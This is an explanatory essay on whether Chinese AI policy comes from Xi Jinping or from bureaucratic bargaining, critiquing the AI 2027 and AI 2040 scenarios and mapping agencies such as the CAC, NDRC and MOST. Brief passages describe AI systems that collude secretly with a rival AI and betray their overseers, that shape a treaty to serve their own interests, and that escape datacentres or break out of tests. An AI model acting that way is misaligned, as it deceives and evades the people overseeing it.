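# Is Chinese AI policy the choice of one leader or the product of a bureaucracy?

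## What does it mean to treat a state as one decision-maker, and how is China's government arranged?

China's government writes rules for artificial intelligence (AI), pays for part of its development and negotiates over it with other countries. Some observers abroad treat this policy as the decision of Xi Jinping, who became General Secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, the country's top post, in November 2012. Others attribute it to the many party, government and military bodies that draft policies, bargain over them and carry them out. The explanation they choose affects their forecasts, especially of how fast China could accept limits on advanced AI and how far other countries could rely on its commitments.

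*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a well-known forecast written as a story, presents a major shift in Chinese AI policy as one leader's decision. In its chapter on mid-2026, Party hawks warn about the race towards human-level AI, and the General Secretary "finally commits fully to the big AI push" and starts to nationalise Chinese AI research. By contrast, the rules for companion chatbots that China published on 10 April 2026 came from five agencies. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists them as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Ministry of Public Security, the State Administration for Market Regulation, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC).

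Xi is not on that list, but the comparison is a little unfair to the forecast. In most countries, the head of government would decide whether to nationalise an industry and would leave chatbot rules to regulators. Part of the disagreement may come from the two sides having different decisions in mind.

### Three ways to explain what a government did

Political scientists had this argument about Washington and Moscow long before AI. The classic statement is *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968), by the Harvard scholar Graham Allison. It gives three separate explanations of the American naval blockade of Cuba, which followed the discovery of Soviet nuclear missiles there in October 1962.

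His first explanation is the usual one, which later writers call the rational actor model. The analyst treats the nation as a single mind with one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of each option's results, and explains an act by finding the goal it served best. On this account, the United States weighed six courses, from doing nothing to invading. It chose the blockade because that showed resolve without an attack, left the next move to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, and placed any clash in the Caribbean, where the US Navy was strongest.

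Explanations based on organisational routine instead treat a government as a loose collection of large organisations. Each does what its procedures have prepared it to do, and leaders choose among the results. On 4 October 1962 the committee in charge of spy flights decided to send a U-2 plane over western Cuba. The flight that found the missiles took place ten days later, on 14 October, though no one in the White House had decided to wait. In the meantime, the State Department pressed for less risky methods, such as drones, while the CIA and the Air Force argued over whose pilots should fly.

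The last explanation is bargaining among officials. The people at the top share power, see different problems and push for different policies, so the outcome may be one that none of them wanted at the start. President Kennedy first preferred an air strike, but his defence secretary Robert McNamara, his brother Robert Kennedy and his aide Theodore Sorensen supported the blockade. In Allison's reading, the President gave more weight to who favoured the strike than to their arguments for it.

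Allison called the one-actor view "fruitful" for many purposes because it compresses thousands of separate acts into something a person can reason about. He thought it best suited to a crisis, in which a few people decide under a threat to the nation's survival. The simplification is therefore reasonable when few people are involved, they give the matter their full attention, and the question is about broad direction rather than particulars.

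Treating a state as one decision-maker misleads on detail, timing and execution. Allison wrote that leaders can "substantially disturb, but not substantially control" large organisations. In the first week of the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the Air Force told Kennedy that it could not guarantee to destroy the missiles with a small, precise strike. Its planners had classed the missiles as "mobile" and so assumed that only heavy bombing would destroy them. In the second week, civilian experts re-examined the question and found that moving the missiles took six days. By then Kennedy had chosen the blockade, partly because the routine classification had ruled out the precise strike he preferred.

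Another of his examples bears more directly on arms control. In the 1960s American officials could not understand why the Soviet Union was building defences against ballistic missiles while seeking better relations with the West. Anyone who treats the Soviet Union as one actor must find a single aim behind both policies. Allison's simpler explanation was that the Soviet air-defence service, the PVO, had the priorities and the budget to continue what it was already doing. To limit such defences by treaty, he added, Soviet leaders would have to interfere with the PVO. They eventually did, and Moscow signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, so bureaucratic momentum slowed the leadership but did not prevent a limit.

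The two alternatives also have problems. Allison's categories overlap, and he himself used the ten-day delay to illustrate both routine and bargaining. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Barton Bernstein reviewed the 1999 edition of the book that grew out of the paper. He argued that it neither explained the crisis nor resolved some of the conceptual problems of the original.

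Evidence is an even harder problem. An analyst can explain a state as a rational actor by imagining its position and asking what would make sense. An account of bargaining needs testimony from the people who bargained, which Allison conceded is rare even in Washington, and it is rarer in Beijing. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 guide to the agencies involved, Sheehan warns that their turf wars are very hard to understand from outside and that parts of his own account are informed speculation. A turf war can therefore be invented after the fact to explain a policy as easily as a grand strategy can.

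### The party-state

China has a Communist Party hierarchy and a state hierarchy, and the Party directs the state at every level. Scholars call this combination a party-state. A Party congress meets every five years and elects a Central Committee of about two hundred full members. The Central Committee formally elects the Politburo, which has about two dozen members, and its Standing Committee of seven, but senior leaders settle the names beforehand. The General Secretary heads all of these bodies. The main state body is the State Council, or cabinet, which is led by Premier Li Qiang and oversees the ministries.

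The same people often hold posts in both the Party and the state. Ding Xuexiang, for instance, sits on the Standing Committee, serves as a vice premier in the State Council and chairs the Party's commission on science and technology. Sheehan judges that real political power lies with the Party, which exerts it through direct reporting lines or Party committees inside state organisations. A minister therefore has a Party committee inside his ministry as well as a Premier above him.

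Central commissions link the Party and state hierarchies. A central commission is a Party body, chaired by a top leader, that sets the direction for one field. It meets only occasionally, and a permanent office, often a ministry or a body of equal rank, does the daily work. Asia Society's *Technology* (2024), a guide to the institutions in this field, describes one example. Xi set up a leading group on internet affairs in 2014, upgraded it to a commission in 2018 and reportedly handed the chair to his close aide Cai Qi in 2023. The commission's office is the CAC, which is also the country's internet regulator under the State Council, so the same staff answers to a Party commission and issues rules as a government agency.

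In March 2023 the Party repeated the pattern for science. It announced a Central Science and Technology Commission, merged four existing leading groups into it, and placed its office in the Ministry of Science and Technology.

Most written AI policy comes from the middle of this structure. According to Sheehan, the ministries, the CAC and the NDRC have issued almost all of China's AI regulations. The bodies above them give political direction and approval but seldom work on the requirements. The State Council has issued large development plans, such as the national AI plan of 2017. The Party leadership and the State Council issue the most important guidance jointly, as they did on 9 October 2026 with guidelines on advanced technology that call for AI to stay "safe, reliable and controllable".

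The level below the centre consists of 31 mainland provinces, counting regions and cities of equal rank. Each has a Party secretary and a governor, and the secretary is the more senior. Most central ministries have a counterpart department in each province, which takes professional guidance from the ministry but usually depends on the provincial leadership for its money and appointments. A central rule can therefore reach a province through several departments at once. When the CAC and three other agencies issued the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated or Composed Content* (2025), they addressed the covering notice to the cyberspace, communications, police and broadcasting authorities of every province.

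Provincial officials also have their own aims, chiefly growth and promotion, and can go further than Beijing wants. Reuters, in *China vows to curb tech investment bubbles, keep AI risks under check* (2026), reported that the October guidelines warned officials against "swarm-like" rushes into high technology and threatened to hold them responsible for major losses from blind investment. Beijing would have little reason to issue such a warning if local governments always did what it wanted.

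The armed forces are outside this structure. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is formally the army of the Party. Its orders come from the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and do not pass through the State Council. The Ministry of National Defence is part of the State Council, but it commands no troops and mostly handles relations with foreign militaries. A rule that five civilian agencies sign does not bind the PLA. The civilian and military chains of command meet only near the top, in Xi's office and in a few joint bodies. One of these, according to Asia Society, is a commission, also chaired by Xi, on moving civilian technology into the military.

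### Why equals have to bargain

Every Chinese public body and official has a rank. Ranks run from national through deputy national, ministerial and deputy ministerial, then down to county and township levels. A province has the same rank as a ministry. The CAC and the market regulator have ministerial rank, while the National Data Administration, which the NDRC manages, is one step lower.

Rank matters because a body can give binding orders only to those beneath it in its own chain of command. MIIT cannot instruct the Ministry of Public Security, and neither can instruct the governor of Guangdong. When two equals disagree, they have to negotiate or take the dispute to a shared superior, which may be a vice premier, a central commission or, in the last resort, the Standing Committee. These superiors have hundreds of other matters to settle, so agencies have good reason to agree among themselves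 and send up only what they cannot resolve.

The rule's effects are visible in China's AI regulations. The Cyberspace Administration of China approved its *Provisional Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) at one of its own executive meetings in May 2023, but the published order of 10 July records the consent of six other agencies, and the heads of all seven signed it. The agency's 2022 order on deepfakes, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*, makes it responsible for coordinating supervision nationally, while the telecoms and police authorities supervise under their own responsibilities. As coordinator, the agency can convene the others and press them, but it cannot overrule them.

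Agencies of equal rank do not have equal influence. Asia Society describes the NDRC as arguably the most powerful of the State Council's ministerial departments, and Sheehan points to its control over funding. The CAC can draw on its commission, and therefore on Cai Qi, who sits on the Standing Committee. An agency with a patron there has a stronger negotiating position than one without, but it still has to negotiate.

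Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg gave the fullest early account of this system in *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of how Beijing decided on large energy projects, including the Three Gorges Dam. They found that authority below the very top was divided among ministries and provinces, each of which could delay a project or demand concessions in return for its support. Big decisions moved forward through consensus-building and side deals, and a leader's approval could be the start of negotiations. The thesis became known as fragmented authoritarianism, where "authoritarianism" refers to the Party's monopoly on power and "fragmented" to the divided authority below the top.

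In 2009 the political scientist Andrew Mertha revised the thesis. He studied disputes over dams in south-western China and found that people the earlier account had left out, such as journalists, non-governmental organisations and dissenting officials, had learned to use the divisions between agencies. They sometimes helped to stop or change a project. He still described the system as authoritarian, but with more people able to take part in the bargaining.

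Many observers hold that Xi has since reversed the trend by moving decisions out of the State Council and into Party commissions that he or his closest colleagues chair. In their view, the superior whom quarrelling agencies share is now closer to them and more active, so a ministry has less room to stall. Asia Society concluded that the 2023 reorganisation significantly weakened the State Council's part in science and technology policy relative to the Party apparatus under Xi. However, fewer and stronger bodies at the top could speed up decisions while agencies and provinces remained as uneven as before in carrying them out.

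### The leader model and the bureaucratic model

In the leader model, China's policy is the choice of one person, the General Secretary, who weighs benefits and drawbacks. This is narrower than Allison's rational actor model, in which the single actor is a nation. In the bureaucratic model, policy is the result of bargaining, routines and uneven execution among party, state and military bodies. This model combines Allison's other two explanations, which were never easy to separate.

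Most careful accounts of China fall between these two views. In one plausible middle position, Xi sets the general direction, intervenes forcefully on a few issues and leaves the rest to the agencies. The balance may also vary by decision. Nationalising the AI industry would be largely Xi's choice, whereas the agencies would largely decide a rule on labelling synthetic video.

A leader's power over his rivals is different from his control over the organisations below him. Political scientists call an autocrat's rule personalist when other members of the elite cannot effectively constrain him. Such a leader gets his way in the Politburo, and there is less bargaining at that level. But he still learns about AI from agencies' reports and chooses among courses of action that the agencies know how to carry out. If we knew that Xi had no rivals, we would therefore know a good deal about who decides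 but much less about what happens after a decision.

The two models also predict different patterns in the policy record. If the leader model is closer to the truth, policy should change sharply when Xi changes his mind, agencies should follow at about the same time, and a foreign government should need to convince only him. If the bureaucratic model is closer, binding rules should come long after a leader's instruction, drafts should change as they pass between agencies, and provinces should apply the same rule differently. Foreign negotiators might then get a sincere promise from one part of the Chinese government that another part had never agreed to keep.

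## How do Western AI scenarios depict Beijing's decisions?

Western scenarios of advanced AI mostly follow the leader model. One man, or a small group that acts like one, learns how close powerful AI is and gives an order, and China carries it out within months. Two of the most detailed scenarios, *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a forecast. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a plan that would require much more of the Chinese state, which would have to keep an agreement for about a decade.

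### The General Secretary changes his mind

*AI 2027* depicts an unnamed General Secretary who wants China to make physical things, distrusts software companies and has held back from a national AI programme. By mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power, much of it old, smuggled or awkward to use. Its leading company, the fictional DeepCent, trails the fictional American leader, OpenBrain, by about six months. The Party's hawks then press the General Secretary to change course, and he gives in.

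In AI 2027, the Chinese leader's decision takes effect quickly. AI companies start sharing information at once, and over the next year the best researchers join a collective under DeepCent. A new zone at the Tianwan nuclear power station receives over 80% of China's new AI chips, and it holds 40% of the country's AI compute by February 2027 and 60% by August. Kokotajlo and his colleagues had real companies such as DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba in mind, so the scenario implies that fierce competitors would give up their best researchers within a year. It does not show ministries drafting the plan or provinces competing to host the zone.

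The scenario mentions corporate resistance only in a footnote. The zone gets 80% of new chips rather than all of them because some companies have already secured large orders for other uses and do not want to hand everything to the national effort. By the end of 2026, the zone's share has passed 90%. Corporate resistance therefore denies the General Secretary a fifth of the new chips for about six months.

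The leadership is also well informed. Chinese spies have worked inside OpenBrain for years, and the Americans do not catch the last one until August 2027. From mid-2026 the leaders weigh whether to steal OpenBrain's current model or wait for a better one, because they expect only one chance. In February 2027 they recognise the importance of a newer model, Agent-2, and order its theft, which succeeds in the same chapter. DeepCent then needs only about a month to run the stolen model almost as efficiently as the Americans run theirs.

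Beijing has factions in this scenario, but they only offer options. In August 2027 the hawks urge action against Taiwan, whose chipmaker TSMC still supplies more than 80% of American AI chips, while the doves propose another attempt at theft, perhaps by breaking into a datacentre. Kokotajlo and colleagues never identify either group, so the hawks could be generals, ministers or security officials. The difference matters for a forecast because a general who favoured a blockade would also command part of it, while a minister would have to persuade the military.

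### Two endings and one Chinese negotiator

In the scenario, China wants an arms control deal before the United States does, but its diplomats fail to get one when they raise the idea in the summer of 2027. The story then splits in two, depending on whether an American oversight committee votes to keep using a suspect AI or to slow down. The vote is 6–4 in both versions.

In the race ending of AI 2027, the General Secretary wants a pause by November 2027. He understands that a sufficiently advanced American AI could bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have frightened him with evidence that such systems may pursue goals of their own. He offers "unprecedented concessions", but OpenBrain's leaders object to stopping while they are winning, and the US President agrees with them. The two countries reach a settlement in 2029, but their AIs propose it and design it to serve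 the AIs' own interests.

In the other ending the Americans slow down, and China's leaders consider war if they cannot get a mutual slowdown. Neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, so nothing happens. The Party then orders DeepCent to adopt a quick method of making its AI safe because it "seems like it'll work to everyone present". Here the scenario comes closest to depicting a flawed Chinese decision process, and the flaw is wishful thinking among the people at one meeting. The July 2028 treaty fails the Party for a different reason. DeepCent's own AI negotiates secretly with its American counterpart and betrays the Chinese leadership, which falls to an AI-assisted coup around 2030.

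In both endings, no Chinese official or agency defies the leadership. Officials carry out orders or argue about them beforehand. DeepCent's AI does defy the leadership, as do the pro-democracy protesters whose movement leads to the coup. The leaders make some serious mistakes, but never because a ministry hid a problem or a province reported progress it had not made.

More people influence decisions on the American side. A whistleblower leaks a memo, Congress sends subpoenas, and OpenBrain's employees protest until the White House drops the idea of replacing their chief executive. The President defers to advisers from the technology industry, who talk him out of nationalisation. A reader can see roughly how an American decision could have gone differently, but not how a Chinese one could have.

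### What had happened by mid-2026

Kokotajlo and colleagues considered their forecast for 2025 and 2026 much better grounded than their forecast for later years, because they could extend existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. The chapter on China's change of course falls in that earlier period, but its central event is a political decision, for which they had no trend to extend.

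By July 2026 the group no longer thought Beijing had made the decision, so by its own later judgement the forecast was wrong about the timing of the awakening. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded on 27 and 28 July, Kokotajlo said that China's leaders probably did not take the loss of human control over AI very seriously and probably believed that time was on their side. The writer Dave Friedman says in his newsletter essay *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the questions and answers published with *AI 2040* go further and suggest that the Party does not yet appreciate the importance of human-level AI at all.

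The rest of the passage has held up no better. The new scenario still shows Alibaba and DeepSeek training models as separate companies in the early 2030s, which would be odd if a state collective had begun to absorb them. The policies China made public in 2026, including the April chatbot rules and the October guidelines on advanced technology, also look more like regulation than nationalisation.

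The missed forecast in *AI 2027* is weaker evidence against the leader model than it may seem. In the scenario, the companies at first share only ideas while they finish their existing work, and outsiders might not notice that for months. The record we see would also fit a General Secretary who looked at the same facts and decided against a national push. The miss shows that *AI 2027* was wrong about what China's leaders would want by a certain date, and it could have been wrong about that even if it had described the bureaucracy perfectly.

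### A deal in 2029

*AI 2040* moves the awakening to the end of the decade. Its Plan A is a joint US–Chinese regime that delays superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the most capable humans, from 2030 to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of both scenarios, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise "by narrative fiat", but its rivals must behave believably and will try to thwart America when that serves them.

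*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique posted on a discussion forum, examines a scenario in which an American president proposes a regime in the late 2020s to enforce a tie in the AI race, and China accepts. China's leaders share the American worries about speed, social disruption and a possible catastrophe. They would also gain from a tie, because China is losing the race. The critique quotes the scenario's description of China as an actor "in whom power would not concentrate by default".

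Under the agreement, each country declares its AI chips, moves almost all of them to licensed datacentres and admits the other's inspectors. The two countries raise a shared limit on AI capabilities together, and each can destroy the other's new datacentres if the agreement collapses. Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare.

The plan gives one example of how decisions would be made inside China once the regime is running. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while in use. Chinese regulators consider the work safe, but their American counterparts want to ban it. The US President telephones Xi Jinping, and after threats and shouting on both sides, Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. Regulators from both countries then work out the details. Unlike in *AI 2027*, Chinese agencies have a view of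 their own, but Xi overrules them after one call. The scene also assumes that Xi, who was born in 1953, will still be in charge in his late seventies.

The plan does allow for Chinese cheating. Alexander describes a state that hides about 1.5% of its compute and uses it to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The project's planners considered a version in which the Party builds a secret datacentre beneath a hydroelectric station, and concluded that such a small project would advance too slowly to win. They put its chances below 10%, according to a comment on the AI Futures Project blog. The commenter replies that the Party might still gain from signing and cheating, because the agreement would slow the Americans down. In each case, someone at the top decides to cheat and the rest of the state keeps the secret.

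Kokotajlo himself gives an example that does not fit this pattern. He told 80,000 Hours that, because of smuggling, the Chinese government might not know where its own chips are. Beijing might then sincerely want an agreement but be unable to prove its compliance, and Washington would naturally suspect a secret project. He therefore thinks it matters more that the Chinese government can find the chips than that the American government can. This argument depends on the bureaucratic model, because the problem arises only if companies and smugglers act without the leadership's orders or knowledge.

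The planners do not expect their recommendation to succeed. The interview summary puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Friedman reports estimates of 3–15% from individual contributors, and a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If the 48% figure assumes that an agreement exists, the chance of reaching one that stays intact for a decade is roughly 2–10%. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even with Plan A in place.

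### Wargames and deterrence

The group has also run about 100 wargames. Most start when companies are a few months from automating AI research, and they run for six or seven turns that cover roughly a year. Players take the parts of presidents, company chiefs and the AIs themselves, and organisers ask them to do what their character realistically would. About ten start from Plan A, on the assumption that the two governments have already agreed in principle.

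In many of the standard games, national leaders let the race continue until something alarming happens, such as an AI escaping from its datacentre, and then abruptly agree to shut everything down, usually too late. Kokotajlo finds this pattern hopeful because options that look impossible today may become possible in a crisis. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union became allies only after Hitler's invasion made it necessary.

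The games are reasonable evidence about how a frightened leader might choose. They are much weaker evidence about how fast a country could act on that choice, because a player acting as head of state can close every datacentre just by saying so. Kokotajlo's account represents China through its leader and mentions no one playing a Chinese regulator, company or province with a reason to delay. The players also start from a world that the organisers wrote, so a game that ends like *AI 2027* is only weak support for that scenario.

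*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, simplifies more drastically. It argues that rivals would sabotage a state's bid for AI dominance, and that this threat would deter such bids much as the threat of retaliation restrains nuclear powers. The theory treats states as the actors and does not depend on how Beijing reaches a decision. That omission is safer in a theory of deterrence than in a forecast, because the theory requires Chinese leaders to notice a threat and order an attack, a more limited task than managing a whole industry.

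The table compares the main Chinese decisions in the two scenarios with those in the games.

| Decision | Who acts for China | What they know | What moves them | Time before it takes effect | Resistance or cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: nationalisation, mid-2026 | General Secretary, under pressure from hawks | China is about six months behind | Fear of losing the race | Immediate information-sharing, full merger within a year | Some companies keep back chips for a few months |
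| *AI 2027*: theft of Agent-2, February 2027 | Party leadership, through spies and hackers | The model's value, from spies inside OpenBrain | Weaker Chinese algorithms | Same month | None |
| *AI 2027*: offer of a pause, November 2027 | General Secretary | Safety researchers' evidence that AI may have its own goals | Fear of regime change and of AI | None, as Washington refuses | None |
| *AI 2027*: treaty, July 2028 | Leadership, with its AI as adviser | What the AI tells them | Fear of an American lead | Chip replacement over several months | The AI betrays the leadership |
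| Plan A: agreement, 2029 | Chinese leadership | China is losing the race | An enforced tie, shared fears | One to two years for monitoring technology | The state may hide about 1.5% of its compute |
| Plan A: dispute over an AI method, 2031 | Xi Jinping, by telephone | Public research logs | American pressure and a matching US ban | One negotiation, then work by regulators | Regulators disagree but do not obstruct |
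| Wargames | Player in the role of leader | Events in the game | Often an escaped AI | Within a game of about a year | Secret state projects in some games |

### Why the writers simplify

The most obvious reason these scenarios show one leader deciding for China is length. *AI 2027* follows an American company month by month and covers China a few paragraphs at a time. Showing half a dozen agencies bargaining over a decision would take much more space.

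The secrecy of Chinese politics is a reason for scenarios to leave out bureaucratic disputes. Outsiders cannot observe Politburo discussions, so a writer who invented a quarrel between two particular ministries would be guessing. Kokotajlo instead reasons from interests, as in Allison's rational actor model. He told 80,000 Hours that experts had been poor at predicting the politics of AI, and that few foresaw the water use of datacentres becoming a public issue. He thinks he can work out what would be in a government's interest, so he depicts its members pursuing that, while accepting that real officials may be confused about it.

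Xi's personal power also helps justify depicting Beijing as a single actor. The scenarios show it deciding whether to nationalise an industry, steal from a foreign company, go to war or sign a treaty. A dominant leader is most likely to keep such decisions for himself, and they often arise in a crisis, where Allison thought the one-actor view most useful.

I think the weakest defence of these scenarios is that they simplify the American side too. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the President shuts down the advanced projects of five companies and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain within about a month, without facing a lawsuit. Plan A goes further, requiring a president who suddenly has foresight and the means to use it. But American readers know about courts and Congress and can allow for the delays, whereas few readers could do the same for China.

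Although the simplification takes up only a few paragraphs of *AI 2027*, the scenario's American tragedy also depends partly on it. By August 2027 China has 10% of the world's compute against 70% for American companies, and centralisation is its only advantage, yet it stays two months behind. That small gap is the main argument against a pause when OpenBrain's safety team asks for one. If the merger of China's AI companies had taken three years, or if half of them had withheld their best engineers, the gap would probably have been wider and the case for pausing stronger.

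Alexander calls Plan A's verification "trustless", meaning that each side gains from the agreement even if it expects the other to cheat as much as it can. If inspectors can count the chips, it should matter less who in Beijing made the promise or how firmly he controls the ministries. But the count has to start from a declaration, which requires the Chinese government to know what its companies own.

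### Friedman's objection and the replies

Dave Friedman mainly objects that Plan A relies on an "awakening". Plan A assumes that Chinese leaders do not want such an agreement now because they have not yet understood what is coming, and that they will want one once they do. Friedman answers that they might understand the risks and still refuse. They could prefer a less capable AI industry under their own control to a more capable international one that exposes their research, restrains their military and weakens the Party. He adds that the scenario overlooks how AI might help the Party concentrate power further at home, even if China never led the world.

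He also thinks the plan wrongly assumes that a shared danger would lead both sides to accept a bargain. China would get access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington is most likely to reject. But an agreement that preserved a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing. In his view, a scenario meant to test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy depends on.

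The forum critique reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. It points out that China leads in batteries, robots, electricity generation and much else, and that its AI models are perhaps eight months behind. It argues that a confident, rising power would not decide within a few years that it could be saved only by one of the most intrusive agreements in history.

Replying to the critique in the comments, one of the scenario's writers conceded that if China catches up, or fails to see that a gap of a few months could be fatal, this "significantly undermines" the explanation of why it would want a deal. The writer added that Washington would then have more reason to want one, since whichever side is behind has more to gain. That is a fair point, but it still depends on a government recognizing the danger of being behind, now Washington rather than Beijing.

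Kokotajlo gives a more developed answer in his interview, although he was not addressing Friedman. He thinks China's leaders might consent for either of two reasons. They may come to fear losing control of AI after more incidents like the one in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked another company, or they may conclude that American compute will keep them behind until it is too late. He also regards the terms as negotiable, and notes that Plan A lets the United States lock in its compute advantage. As evidence that governments can change course quickly, he cites the Trump administration, which went from opposing AI regulation to halting the deployment of an Anthropic model over security fears. He gives no comparable example from China.

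Neither route fully answers Friedman's objection. Both explain how Chinese leaders might come to share the planners' beliefs, but he argues that they could share those beliefs and still give sovereignty more weight. Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies before inviting China to do the same, because he thinks a government that has already made a sacrifice is easier to believe. That order would give a sceptical Chinese leader better evidence of American intentions, but it would not change his priorities.

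Friedman mostly argues within the leader model himself. He treats the Party as having a single set of aims and disagrees with Plan A about what they are. He departs from that model when he discusses state capacity, which he says governments have for particular tasks and cannot simply create when they are frightened enough. China is good at financing infrastructure, allocating land and power, and directing firms. It is much less suited to independent audits or to truthful disclosure of work with military links. A General Secretary could want the agreement as much as the one in *AI 2027* does and still lead a state that is bad at complying with it.

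The forum critique similarly objects that the planners treat the international regime as a "point mass", the physicist's term for a body with no size or parts. The plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of mutual threats. The reply defended this arrangement as better than the status quo and invited suggestions. "Point mass" also describes how the plan treats China. Kokotajlo gives the most detail about China's side when he compares the agreement to the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. He does not say which Chinese bodies would send them, or which of those bodies would have to give something up.

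## Which civilian bodies shape Chinese AI policy, and what does each want?

On China's civilian side, running an agreement like Plan A would fall mostly to five bodies: the CAC, the NDRC, MIIT, the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA). Their formal duties are public, but what their officials want mostly has to be inferred from those duties and from past behaviour. Sheehan, the main source for much of what follows, sometimes relies on what people in China have told him.

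The leader among these bodies has changed over the past decade. MOST carried out the 2017 national AI plan, the CAC took over when it began issuing binding rules in 2021, and the NDRC became a coordinator after ChatGPT's release, without a public announcement.

### MOST and the 2017 plan

In its July 2017 plan, the State Council promised that China would lead the world in AI by 2030. Calero, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared the plan with four other Chinese documents on AI and found it vague about who would do the work. In practice, MOST did much of it. Sheehan thinks the ministry was probably the plan's lead author and is sure that it led the implementation. A Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy, which draws on Sheehan's earlier research, describes how the ministry set up advisory committees and directed money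 to research and applications while the CAC stayed on the margins.

The Ministry of Science and Technology worked mainly through grants and expert advice, which give it little influence over large companies with their own money. Its committees published principles on AI ethics, and some of the wording survives in the Global AI Governance Initiative that China announced in October 2023.

The Party reorganisation of March 2023 raised MOST's status but cut its duties. The ministry became the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission, and its minister, Yin Hejun, gained direct access to the commission's chair, Ding Xuexiang. But Asia Society records that, in the same reform, MIIT gained responsibility for developing high-tech industry and the NDRC took over planning how science should promote economic growth. MOST led the early push to make ethics reviews mandatory for research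 in sensitive fields, but MIIT was in charge when the requirement became a final regulation in 2025.

People in China have told Sheehan that the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) is now supposed to be "the OSTP of China", after the White House office that advises the president on science. The comparison is loose because MOST also funds a good deal of research. It probably wants large national projects and the role of telling the leadership where AI is heading. Outsiders cannot see how much influence that advice has.

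### The CAC and binding rules

By 2020 hundreds of millions of Chinese people were using apps whose algorithms chose their news and videos, and the Party worried that personalized feeds would displace the stories it wanted everyone to see. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which already policed online content, issued rules on recommendation algorithms at the end of 2021, deepfakes in late 2022 and generative AI in July 2023. To apply them, it made companies register their algorithms and test their models before release. By the Carnegie Endowment's count, companies filed 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 the year before.

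The CAC can also seriously damage a company that crosses it. In mid-2021 it investigated the ride-hailing firm DiDi over its New York listing, blocked its app and stopped it from registering new users. DiDi eventually delisted. The CAC also controls a fund that owns small stakes, known as golden shares, in companies such as ByteDance and Weibo.

For most of the past five years, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) tested AI mainly for political risk, which Chinese officials call "content security". Sheehan sees a change over roughly the last two years. In 2025, two bodies that he lists under the CAC, the standards committee TC260 and the cybersecurity coordinator CNCERT, published a second version of China's AI Safety and Governance Framework. It covers extreme risks, including loss of human control over AI. TC260 has since set up a working group on AI safety and now uses the framework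 to guide its new technical standards.

This could reflect real concern about advanced AI or an agency's wish to extend its existing testing system to new subjects, and either motive would produce the same standards.

It is also not entirely clear who controls TC260. Asia Society places it under the national standards administration, which is part of the market regulator, rather than under the CAC. Both descriptions may be right, since Sheehan warns that some links on his charts exist only on paper and others only in practice. This would matter if a foreign government wanted to agree with China on tests for frontier models, because TC260 would probably write the Chinese ones.

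### The NDRC as unannounced coordinator

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, China's leaders saw that Chinese companies had fallen behind. The economy was also weak, growing by only 3.1% that year. The leaders had spent two years restraining technology companies and now wanted them to catch up. According to Sheehan, they apparently gave the NDRC the job of coordinating AI policy across the ministries.

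No public document announces this role. Sheehan has heard that an NDRC vice-chair leads an interagency working group, but he could not confirm this and does not know how well the coordination works. The written evidence is indirect. The NDRC is listed second, after the CAC, on the 2023 generative AI measures, and the Carnegie Endowment treats the order of signatures as a partial measure of influence. The NDRC also leads the State Council's AI+ plan, which aims to spread AI through the economy.

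The signatures are weaker evidence than they look, because the NDRC did not sign the 2025 rule on labelling AI-generated content and was already prominent before ChatGPT. Calero lists it first, ahead of MOST, MIIT and the CAC, among the four bodies that wrote a three-year AI plan in May 2016. It may sign early when a document concerns growth and not sign when it concerns content. I would put more weight on the AI+ assignment, which gives the agency work to direct.

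Besides its hold over funding, the NDRC has long run the five-year planning process. It entered recent AI policy through computing infrastructure, first with a project called "Eastern Data, Western Compute" and then with a plan to join the country's datacentres into one network. It has also promoted reviews that check new regulations for their likely effect on business, which gives it a reason to comment on other agencies' rules. This suggests that it wants more computing power, more use of AI and fewer rules that deter investors.

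Several senior leaders above the NDRC have ties to it. He Lifeng, a vice premier who leads on economic relations with the United States, was an NDRC vice-chair and then its chair between 2014 and 2022, and his protégé Zheng Shanjie now runs it. Ding Xuexiang's State Council portfolio formally includes the NDRC. Ding and He Lifeng both work under Premier Li Qiang. Sheehan says he does not know how much these ties matter.

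Some of the NDRC's new authority came from the CAC. The 2023 reform moved responsibility for the economic uses of data from the CAC to the NDRC's National Data Administration. The administration's first director came from the CAC, which Sheehan suggests may have been a compromise.

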